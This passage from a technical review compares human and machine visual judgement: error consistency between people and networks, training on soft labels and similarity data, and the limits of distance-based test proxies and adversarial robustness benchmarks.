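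Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used κ to compare people with 16 CNNs. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CNNs agreed with one another much more closely. The highest κ was 0.793, between two CNNs with very different depths, 121 layers and 18. CNNs that did better on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the shape-texture images.

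*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) later reported a larger comparison, in which 90 people and 52 networks classified the same images. The images came from 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. People saw each image for only a fifth of a second, to make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Results from three of the networks show that accuracy is only loosely connected to agreement with people.

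| Network | Accuracy on the altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP learned from 400 million images with text from the web and had the highest κ of all 52 networks. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images, was the most accurate network and beat people overall, but it agreed with them less than the much weaker ResNet-50 did. The cap on κ may partly explain this, since Klein and colleagues point out that a network can score as less human-like simply because it makes fewer errors than people.

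More accurate networks made more human-like errors on the sets of sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture, but not on the other 12 sets. An engineer who tested only sketches could wrongly conclude that greater accuracy always makes a network's errors more human-like.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suspected that networks agree with one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. They tested this by changing either the architecture or the training images. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and a different CNN trained on the same data, but only 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on the repainted version that removes texture as a cue. On silhouettes, the two values were much closer, 0.71 and 0.67. Still, the training data seem to affect the boundary's location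 more than the architecture does, which fits the earlier evidence about texture.

Many newer networks learn from billions of web images, including blurred and noisy ones, so they may do well on the older tests because the distortions are familiar. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that rarely appear online. One rebuilds a picture from small pictures of other things. The study compared 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, with 58 vision models and two general-purpose AI models. The best models matched the best people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues had found about the same range with older models, so Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

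### How reliable the rankings are

κ depends on how often two observers share an error, and errors may be rare, so a few images can change it considerably. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. This is roughly the size of the gap that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found between people and machines.

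When Klein and colleagues resampled the 2021 data thousands of times, people still agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. That gap held up because it is an average over many people and conditions. The ranking of the networks was less certain, since every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, CLIP came first on error consistency, but any of the other top ten could have been second.

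Some of the remaining gap may come from how κ is calculated. People's accuracies tend to be closer to one another's than to a network's, so the cap on κ is usually higher when both observers are people. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each observer on at least 1,000 images and using images that people get right about half the time, because κ then no longer depends on the network's accuracy.

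### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

Averages over many distortions can also hide differences between easy and hard images. A blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5% cannot be compared directly, and some settings make images unrecognisable to anyone. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put 65 distortion conditions from the 2021 data on a single scale, based on how much each reduces human accuracy.

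They first converted each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)), because accuracies on clear images bunch up near 100%. The score for a distortion is then

Δ = (mean log-odds with the distortion − mean log-odds without it) / standard deviation without it.

On clear images, people's mean log-odds of answering correctly was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 50%, where the log-odds are 0, therefore scores −2.14/0.28, or about −7.6.

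The scores fell into four groups: almost no effect, mild, severe and extreme. The researchers left out the extreme group because people were guessing, so shared errors would be uninformative. They then compared people with 31 networks: CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who both got an image wrong chose the same wrong label. κ does not distinguish between two observers who both mistake a dog for a cat and two who mistake it for different things, such as a cat and a boat, although the first two are more alike.

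Xu, Dickens and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the agreement between people on the same images. Vision-language models and CNNs agreed with people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion. Under severe distortion, CNNs fell behind both other groups, with a κ close to 0 for heavy blur and noise. The vision-language models were thus the most consistent across distortion levels, but no network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

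An engineer who chose a CNN because it errs like a person in light noise could therefore be badly misled about how it errs in heavy noise. The choice should depend on how common each level of distortion is in the operational profile. But the images show everyday objects in 16 categories, so the rankings may not hold for fog on a road or a grainy medical scan. The researchers also acknowledge that the differences between families may come from training data instead of architecture, because the vision-language models learned from different images and from text. Each condition had only four human participants, so Klein and colleagues' warning about small samples also applies to the results for individual networks here.

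The vision-language models in this comparison, versions of CLIP and BLIP, are several years old, and newer ones may be closer to people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares people's and models' descriptions of complex scenes. Older models' descriptions were worse than the lowest-ranked human ones, while those of newer multimodal models were similar to people's. However, a model can describe a clear scene well and still make unusual errors on a distorted one.

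Sorting images by human difficulty may affect the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 study in which researchers cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer identify the object. If 90% of people recognise one version and only 20% recognise the next smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.7. On these images the average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines, and the researchers concluded that people use visual features that machines lack. But when a later study used images that a machine had selected, the deep network had a larger gap than people did. Sorting the distortions by how much they reduce a network's accuracy might likewise change Xu, Dickens and colleagues' rankings.

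### Changes that mislead both networks and people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether adversarial examples also affect people. They defined an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, because if a mistake meant a departure from human judgement, no example could fool people. They treated the original image's label as correct and kept the changes small enough that someone with unlimited time would still choose that label. In effect, they tested hurried viewers against the judgement of unhurried ones.

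The researchers altered images to fool ten CNNs at once, because changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. In front of each CNN they added a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, much as the human eye does away from the centre of gaze. They could shift each pixel by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, four times the limit of 8 common in tests of networks. Changes of this size are visible on a screen, but a cat is still recognisable.

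Thirty-eight people saw images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Some of the cat images had changes that made the networks label them "dog". People might make more mistakes on these simply because the changes spoiled the picture, so other images carried the same kind of change turned upside down, which spoils the picture about as much but no longer points towards "dog". In a further test, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of something else, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". Neither label was correct, so a preference for "dog" would have to come from the change.

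Elsayed and colleagues found that the altered images influenced people's choices. Some patterns that mislead networks therefore seem to affect human vision too, at least in the first moments of viewing, so the contrast between features that only networks use and features that people use is less absolute than it appears. The result doesn't show that such images would fool someone who has time to look properly, and the much smaller changes that fool a single network may not affect people at all.

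### Different images with the same response

Researchers use metamers to find differences that people notice but a network ignores. Metamers are physically different inputs that produce the same response in an observer. The green light and the coloured static in the previous section are metamers for the linear classifier.

A researcher can start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the activity in one layer of a deep network matches the activity that a photograph produces. If people see the same object in the result as in the photograph, the network may be ignoring much the same details as they do. If they see only noise, the network is ignoring differences that matter to people, as it does with invariance examples.

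Metamers can reveal similarities between human and machine perception as well as differences. Elsayed and colleagues cite earlier work that used a CNN-like model to make different images that people couldn't tell apart when they saw them briefly and kept their eyes on a fixed point. Hu and colleagues list metamers among the methods that have shown models making confident predictions about images that people find ambiguous or misleading. Two metamers can differ in almost every pixel, so a search inside a small norm ball around the photograph would miss many of them.

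## How is human judgement put into the training data?

Engineers can measure how far a trained network's decision boundary lies from people's, but they can also choose, before training, what information about human judgement to include in the data. They usually include very little, giving each image one class name even if the people who labelled it disagreed.

### From an answer to a number

Suppose a company needs labels for street scenes. It writes instructions with a fixed list of classes, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a rule for awkward cases like a person pushing a bicycle. Several annotators look at each image and each picks a class. The company then takes a majority vote or asks a senior annotator to adjudicate. It stores the winner as a hard label, which gives that class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy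 between the label p and the network's predicted probabilities q:

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ.

Every stage discards some information about human judgement. A fixed list of classes excludes answers that the human oracle is allowed to give, such as "both" and often "cannot tell". A single click hides the annotator's doubt, and the vote discards minority answers. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives an example from a language task in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another. A typical split is 62% for "entailment", 25% for "neutral" and 13% for "contradiction", but the network is trained only on "entailment". Adjudication may give a better answer than a vote, but it also hides that the item was hard.

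With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the label is "cyclist" and the network gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "pedestrian" or to "empty road", although mistaking a cyclist for empty road could be far more dangerous.

Votes are also unstable near the boundary. If 60% of all annotators would choose "cyclist", the majority of a five-person panel will choose "pedestrian" about 32% of the time. Two nearly identical images can therefore get opposite labels in the training set, and a network that fits both has to bend its boundary between them, as in Nakkiran's experiment with noisy labels.

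### Six votes to four

A soft label keeps the share of annotators' votes that each class received. For example, if six of ten annotators call an image "cyclist" and four call it "pedestrian", the soft label is 0.6 for "cyclist" and 0.4 for "pedestrian". The table gives the cross-entropy of two possible predictions.

| Predicted probability of "cyclist" | Hard label (1, 0) | Soft label (0.6, 0.4) |
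|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards certainty. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.6 and nearly three times as high at 0.99.

Both labels put "cyclist" first, so a network that fitted either one perfectly would give this image the same top label. The soft label also indicates roughly how close the image is to the human boundary. An image with a six-to-four split is probably near that boundary, unlike one with a ten-to-nil split, but both get the same hard label. A network trained on hard labels can easily become confident about images that people find doubtful, which is an error in Xu and colleagues' table.

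Engineers can also discourage overconfidence by label smoothing, which needs no extra annotations. It takes a share α of the probability from the recorded class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With two classes and α = 0.3, every label becomes 0.85 for the recorded class and 0.15 for the other, even for images on which everyone agreed. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends collecting several annotations per image instead, which is more expensive, because a network can then learn which images are ambiguous.

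Kohli's results support this. Kohli compared soft labels with five strengths of smoothing, using 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 judgements each. The correlation between the network's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.643 with soft labels and at most 0.489 with smoothing. Accuracy hardly differed between the two methods.

### Half a million judgements

Medical researchers had already trained classifiers on experts' probabilities, but *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) established the method for image recognition. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. The 2,571 participants had to choose one of ten classes, with no "cannot tell" option. Most of the disagreement was over about 30% of the images.

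Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of CNN on these vote shares and, for comparison, on the ordinary labels. Using the vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical examples, such as an ibex for "deer" or a zebra for "horse". The networks' probabilities improved more than their top answers did. Cross-entropy on the less typical images fell by 38%, and the networks became much less confident when they were wrong but only slightly less confident when they were right.

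The evidence on adversarial examples is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under a simple one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks. They raised one network's accuracy from 24% to 35% but lowered another's from 22% to 19%. A stronger, multi-step attack reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with soft labels. Peterson and colleagues point out that the loss rose more slowly with soft labels, so an attacker has to work harder, but 1% accuracy is still far too low for use in a car. Adversarial training gave far better protection in Crawford and colleagues' tests.

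Human data is still needed with adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and Lapid, 2026) compared four robust networks with 60 people, using images designed to make pairs of other networks disagree. The robust networks predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority answer of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other robust networks.

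### Corrected labels or softer ones?

Peterson and colleagues' comparison mixes two effects, because fifty-one votes can both soften a label and correct a wrong one. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated these effects using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a set of artificial blends of two digits whose labels were generated by a network.

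They asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and about six people judged each image. The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blends. They trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. The table shows the changes in accuracy, measured against the new majority labels, for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks.

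| Test images | Gain from new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators unanimous | −0.4 points | +1.6 points |
| Handwritten, annotators divided | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended, annotators unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Blended, annotators divided | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Correcting the labels helped a lot, but only where the original labels were poor. Softening them added a few points whether the original labels were good or poor, though some of the gains on handwritten digits are small compared with the variation between training runs. As in the 2019 study, the probabilities improved more. On handwritten digits about which annotators disagreed, the statistical distance between LeNet's probabilities and people's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft ones.

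*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10H itself. The network was 85.7% accurate when trained on majority votes and 86.9% when trained on vote shares, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. But training on vote shares reduced its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 7.0 to 1.9 percentage points.

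They also found that the loss function doesn't need soft labels. An engineer can draw one of each image's votes at random on each pass through the training data. The street image is then labelled "cyclist" in about six passes out of ten. If the network predicts "cyclist" with probability 0.6, the average loss is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 ≈ 0.673, the same as with the soft label. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh had only five votes per image, random draws did slightly better than soft labels, although they ran each comparison only five times.

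The number of annotators an engineer needs depends on the purpose. Pavlovic and colleagues got better-calibrated networks with about six annotators per image. Kohli found that around ten were enough to match the overall distribution of answers, but identifying the most ambiguous items took 20 to 50. Sampling error partly explains this difference. If the true share of "cyclist" answers is 0.6, an estimate from six people has a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.07 for 50 people.

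In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) tried to get more information from each annotator by asking for a soft label instead of a single choice. They matched earlier results with far fewer annotators, but each label took much longer to give. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided asking for numerical estimates because psychologists have found that people are bad at giving them.

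Overall, soft labels seem to improve a network's confidence estimates quite a lot but its accuracy only a little. That is still valuable in a car that hands control to a person when its confidence is low.

### When the label is a diagnosis

Doctors judge a test against an answer they call the reference standard. For a scan, it might come from a panel of specialists, a biopsy or later follow-up of the patient, and each can be wrong in a different way.

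On a panel, several specialists read the same scan separately and then vote or discuss it. If each of three readers is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. But readers with similar training may make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

Agreement between readers can also look better than it is when disease is rare. Suppose two radiologists each flag 10 scans out of 100 as suspicious and agree on 90 of the 100. They flagged only five scans in common, and each flagged five that the other did not. If a dataset stores only one reader's verdict, its labels would depend heavily on which radiologist read each scan.

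A biopsy gives more direct evidence of disease than a scan, but a pathologist still has to interpret the tissue, and the needle can miss the tumour. Doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied patients will leave out many of the cancers that no reader noticed. Follow-up can recover some of these by recording who later becomes ill, but it may take years, and a cancer found two years later may not have been visible on the original scan.

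A label can record a panel's opinion or the outcome found at follow-up, and the choice affects what counts as an error. If the medical expert is the oracle, as in the survey by Huang and colleagues, a network that finds a tumour the experts miss has made an error, even if a biopsy later confirms the tumour. If the label records the outcome, the experts made the error. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) mentions reports of networks that outperform people in biomedical tasks where biology provides a definitive answer. For these tasks, it seems wrong to treat every disagreement with human judgement as a fault. A road sign is different because it means whatever drivers are supposed to understand by it.

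Training on outcomes, such as biopsy results, doesn't prevent a network from learning shortcuts. If doctors had drawn surgical ink around the lesions that worried them, the ink that misled the skin-lesion network would also predict biopsy results. It is also unclear how much soft labels would help in medicine. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending their results to medical imaging, where the ambiguity has different sources.

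### Is labelling error irreducible?

In their survey, Huang and colleagues set annotators' mistakes aside as Bayes error. Bensalem and colleagues, including Huang, later added that training cannot reduce Bayes error, but engineers can reduce it when they collect and prepare the data.

On blended digits that all the annotators labelled the same way, a LeNet trained on the generated labels matched those labels 89.6% of the time but matched the annotators' labels only 77.7% of the time. An engineer who tested it against the generated labels would have missed the difference. Retraining with people's majority labels raised its agreement with the annotators to 92.5%. A network produced the faulty labels here, but human mistakes that follow a pattern could move a decision boundary in the same way.

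The survey treats two kinds of labelling problem as one. If annotators split six to four because a photograph is blurred, asking more people won't settle the label, although a better camera might. If someone clicked the wrong button, or the instructions didn't cover people pushing bicycles, a competent person could still give a clear answer, and the network is learning the wrong one. This second kind of error is avoidable by the survey's own definition, which uses the oracle and not the recorded label. Ignoring labelling mistakes is reasonable when comparing training algorithms, but not when deciding whether a system is safe.

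An image's original and new labels can differ without either being a mistake. Pavlovic and colleagues describe a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but that most readers see as a 1. MNIST's original labels record what the writer meant, while the new ones record what readers see, and the right choice depends on what the network is for.

### Teaching a network what looks alike

Even a soft label covers only the classes on the list. It doesn't tell the network that a lizard is more like a dog than like a fern. An ordinary network may place lizards near plants because they share colours and backgrounds, according to Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Their method, AligNet, uses people's judgements of similarity to correct this:

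1. They start with an existing dataset in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out.
2. They take a large pretrained network, the "teacher", which represents each image as a list of numbers x. They learn a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that makes the similarities between these lists predict people's choices, including how divided people were. A penalty keeps W close to a simple rescaling, so that the teacher doesn't lose what it already knows.
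3. They sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the adjusted teacher, and draw sets of three with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher gives the probability that each pair is the most similar.
4. They train other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities, with another penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

Suppose the teacher's similarity scores are 2 for lizard and dog, 1 for lizard and fern, and 0 for dog and fern. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total of the results gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student therefore learns that the fern is probably, but not certainly, the odd one out.

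Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on new judgements from 473 people. For sets drawn from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than a single person matched the majority of the others (62%). The students' uncertainty also tracked how long people took to answer. Their accuracy improved by up to 9.5 points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

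The gains were smaller on sets that tested the border between classes, where a car might need them most, and many of the original networks already did about as well as people on those sets. The students also learn from simulated human judgement, which is risky given what happened with the generated digit labels, though the researchers checked the results against real people. In a separate comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that nine AligNet models predicted people's odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the networks they were built from.

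Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context, and that similarity judgements may differ between people and cultures. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) address the first problem in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. One of their examples uses images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people also see a deer, they pick the canoe. Born and colleagues let the extra image change how much each feature counts towards similarity. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, including for AligNet models.

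Some of this benefit may be achievable without collecting similarity judgements. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks that learned only very broad categories agreed with human similarity judgements more closely than ordinary classifiers or CLIP did. But none of these studies shows that a network that agrees more closely with human similarity judgements makes fewer dangerous mistakes on the road.

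### Teaching a network where to look

A network can give the right label for the wrong reason, such as by relying on the ink around a lesion. Fel and colleagues tried to prevent this by training networks using data on which parts of an image people consider important. The data came from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a picture until a partner recognises it. Averaging many players' choices produced maps of the important areas in 196,499 ImageNet pictures.

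The network needs a comparable map. Fel and colleagues calculate how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's output, and treat the pixels with the largest effect as the important ones. They put both maps on the same scale, keep only the areas of above-average importance and compare them at several levels of detail. The training loss is then

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ × (difference between the maps) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights).

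The setting λ₁ determines how strongly training favours matching the human map over fitting the labels. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. For pictures without a human map, training uses the labels alone.

Before trying this, Fel and colleagues compared 84 existing networks with the human maps and found that, above a certain accuracy, more accurate networks matched people less well. With the new loss, a vision transformer's agreement with the maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Its behaviour also became more like people's in a test that the training had not targeted, in which 199 participants had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal.

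The maps are an imperfect record of human attention. They show where players clicked rather than where they looked, and the partner in ClickMe was a neural network, so players may have learned to reveal whatever helped the network. People also tend to mark the middle of a picture. A single average map, used for every image, matched the human maps better than about half of the 84 networks did. Fel and colleagues tested only object recognition on ImageNet and didn't apply the method to very large models such as CLIP.

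In medicine, a loss like this might stop a network from relying on surgical ink, because no doctor would mark the ink as a sign of cancer. But it would also discourage the network from using a real sign of disease that doctors haven't noticed. If the labels record outcomes so that the network can improve on expert opinion, training it to look only where experts look could undo some of that advantage.

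## What stands in for a human when a network is tested?

Soft labels, similarity judgements and maps of attention bring human judgement into training. Testers need it too, because a network's label for an image doesn't show whether the label is right. In an ordinary test set, people have already labelled every image. But to test how the network behaves between those images, a tester has to create new ones, usually too many for people to label. Engineers use a proxy instead, a computable rule or dataset in place of human judgement.

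### Close enough to a labelled image

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, begin with the ideal, a network that matches perfect human perception on every possible input. They call this impractical, because there are too many inputs and human labels cost too much. In its place they take a set X of correctly labelled inputs and a distance limit b. A new input x′ passes the test if X contains an input x for which

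‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ b, and the network gives x′ and x the same label.

If the two inputs are close but the network labels them differently, the pair counts as an adversarial example. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses the same proxy, treating two inputs within a very small distance as the same to a human. Its formal test rule requires only that a test input lie in the norm ball around a correctly labelled one. The tester then uses the correct label as the expected label and must still compare the network's label with it.

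A program can apply this rule to thousands of inputs without asking anyone. Sun and colleagues generated test pairs for ten small digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate on ordinary images. Between 2.4% and 21.1% of the pairs were adversarial examples, depending on the network and how the pairs were generated. Whether a person would also call these errors depends on b and on how distance is measured. Sun and colleagues say that b has to suit the problem and that researchers have no consensus on which distance measure to use.

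### A tilted 1 and an altered 3

Suppose an image of a 1 is a white vertical line on a black background, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. If we rotate it by 10 degrees, anyone would still read a 1, but 14 of the 20 white pixels move sideways, assuming the software rounds each to the nearest position. Each move turns one pixel black and another white, so 28 pixels change. The L₀ distance between the two images is therefore 28, the L₂ distance is √28 ≈ 5.3, and the L_∞ distance is 1, the largest possible.

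Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. The L₀ distance between the two images is therefore 20, and the L₂ distance is at most √20 ≈ 4.5. By both measures, the 5 is closer to the original 3 than the tilted 1 is to the upright 1. The L_∞ distance doesn't help either, because a ball large enough to include the tilted 1 includes every possible image.

The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L₂ distance of 19. Adding random noise of the same L₂ size to the original photograph made no perceptible difference. A network should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but L₂ distance doesn't distinguish the two changes.

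### Why no single radius works

Tramèr and colleagues say a distance is aligned with the human oracle if every input with the same human label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. They show that if the distance isn't aligned, no radius prevents both kinds of error.

In the one-number traffic light, for example, people answer "stop" below 0.45 and "go" above 0.55, so an input at 0.60 is a "go". The nearest "stop" is just over 0.15 away, while 0.90, which is also a "go", is 0.30 away. If an engineer requires the network to keep its label only within 0.10 of 0.60, it may still label 0.90 "stop", which would be an adversarial example. If the engineer extends the radius to 0.30, the network has to label 0.40 "go" although people would say "stop", which is an invariance example.

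More labelled inputs would help here, since a second one at 0.85 would cover 0.90 with a small radius. This works on a line, which a handful of inputs can cover, but an image of 784 pixels can vary in far too many ways.

A better distance would also help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfectly aligned one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Someone who had such a distance could take one labelled example of each class and give any new image the label of the closest example, which would always be correct because the distance is aligned. The proof does not establish how good an imperfect distance can be.

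### Forty people and a provably robust network

To test the trade-off, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a handwritten digit and looks for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then changes the original towards that image within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit.

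| Change to the image | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A limited number of pixels (typically 25), by program | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

They then gave the relabelled images to several networks. With changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network matched the new human label on 33% of the images. A network adversarially trained to withstand changes of exactly that size matched none. There were few such images, but at the other limits too, every defended network matched fewer of the human labels than the undefended one. In a further series of networks, training against larger changes led to less agreement with people.

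The provably robust network from the first section kept the original label on 96 of the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, but it agreed with people on only 63. This fits the table, where people relabelled 37% of the images, because a network that almost never changes its label will be wrong roughly as often as people change theirs.

A change of 0.4 is large. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits because no other image task had networks that could withstand substantial changes. An engineer could reasonably reply that the limits used for photographs are much smaller, so the proxy should still work for them.

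### Attacks that spoil the picture

That reply has weakened as networks have improved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that correctly classified 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, a record at the time, after AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs, had changed each pixel by up to 8/255. They then looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

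Three people and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled these images. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four gave it the original label or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like another class. These raters had no time limit, whereas Elsayed and colleagues had to hurry their viewers to get an effect.

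Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90.5%. The usual benchmark therefore penalises networks for "errors" that people also make, and a score of 100% is the wrong target. But when Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, the gap between the network and people stayed at about 17 percentage points, because the network's accuracy rose to 79.5% and the estimate for people rose to 96.5%.

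The human evidence is weak because all three raters belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Still, the raters were on average 25 points more accurate on the unattacked versions of the same images, so the attack must have caused most of their difficulty.

### Images that no ball contains

The distance rule also gives no label for inputs far from every labelled image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explored this region by starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident in a chosen class. For an ordinary network, the results still looked like noise, so a person would answer "cannot tell" while the network confidently classifies the image as a cat.

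To estimate how varied these images are, they measured the variance λⱼ of the images along each independent direction and calculated

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ².

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, d was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network accepted, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, but even the best had about 250. CLIP behaved like the ordinary network, and its value was about as high for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

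Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do. The size of that gap is uncertain because they compared the images networks accept with natural photographs, and people also recognise cats in many other pictures, such as cartoons and grainy copies. But accepting the noise images is clearly an error, and robustness scores may not reveal it. One network withstood attack on 43% of test images, yet the images it accepted were unrecognisable for all ten classes. For the most robust network shown, the accepted images were recognisable as animals in a few classes, such as horse and dog.

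### Measuring what looks different

One way to improve the proxy is to replace pixel distance with an estimate of how different two images look. A learned perceptual distance does this by comparing the activity the images produce inside a network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It can treat a slightly rotated digit as close to the original. But two images that produce the same activity in that network, like the metamers described earlier, would have a distance of zero even if one looked like static.

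Two images can also look alike but need different labels. Two photographs of a traffic light, one at red and one at green, look almost identical except for a few bright pixels. A distance measure that perfectly matched people's overall impression would put them close together, and a tester who relied on it would expect the same label for both.

Older measures of image quality use a formula instead of a trained network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use one called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives a change. They define the visual change as

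Δᵥ = 1 − VIF,

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They cite evidence that VIF comes closer to people's opinions than other quality measures do. It works only for changes that resemble a local loss of signal plus noise, such as blur or poor contrast, so it couldn't score the tilted 1.

### Rain should not change the steering

A tester can also write a rule for how the network should respond to a particular kind of change, instead of measuring distances. One such rule is that rain should not change the steering, and the driving controller in the survey by Huang and colleagues breaks it. To check the rule, the tester runs the network on a clear image and a rainy version of it, then compares the outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It needs no human label for either image, and it isn't limited to small changes in the pixels.

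But the rule holds only up to a point, which the tester has to choose. Light rain should not change the steering, but a downpour may hide the road completely, and a careful driver would slow down well before that. A network that steers the wrong way in both versions also passes, because its outputs match. Artificial rain may also look unlike real rain, in which case the test result is weak evidence of how the network would steer on a real road.

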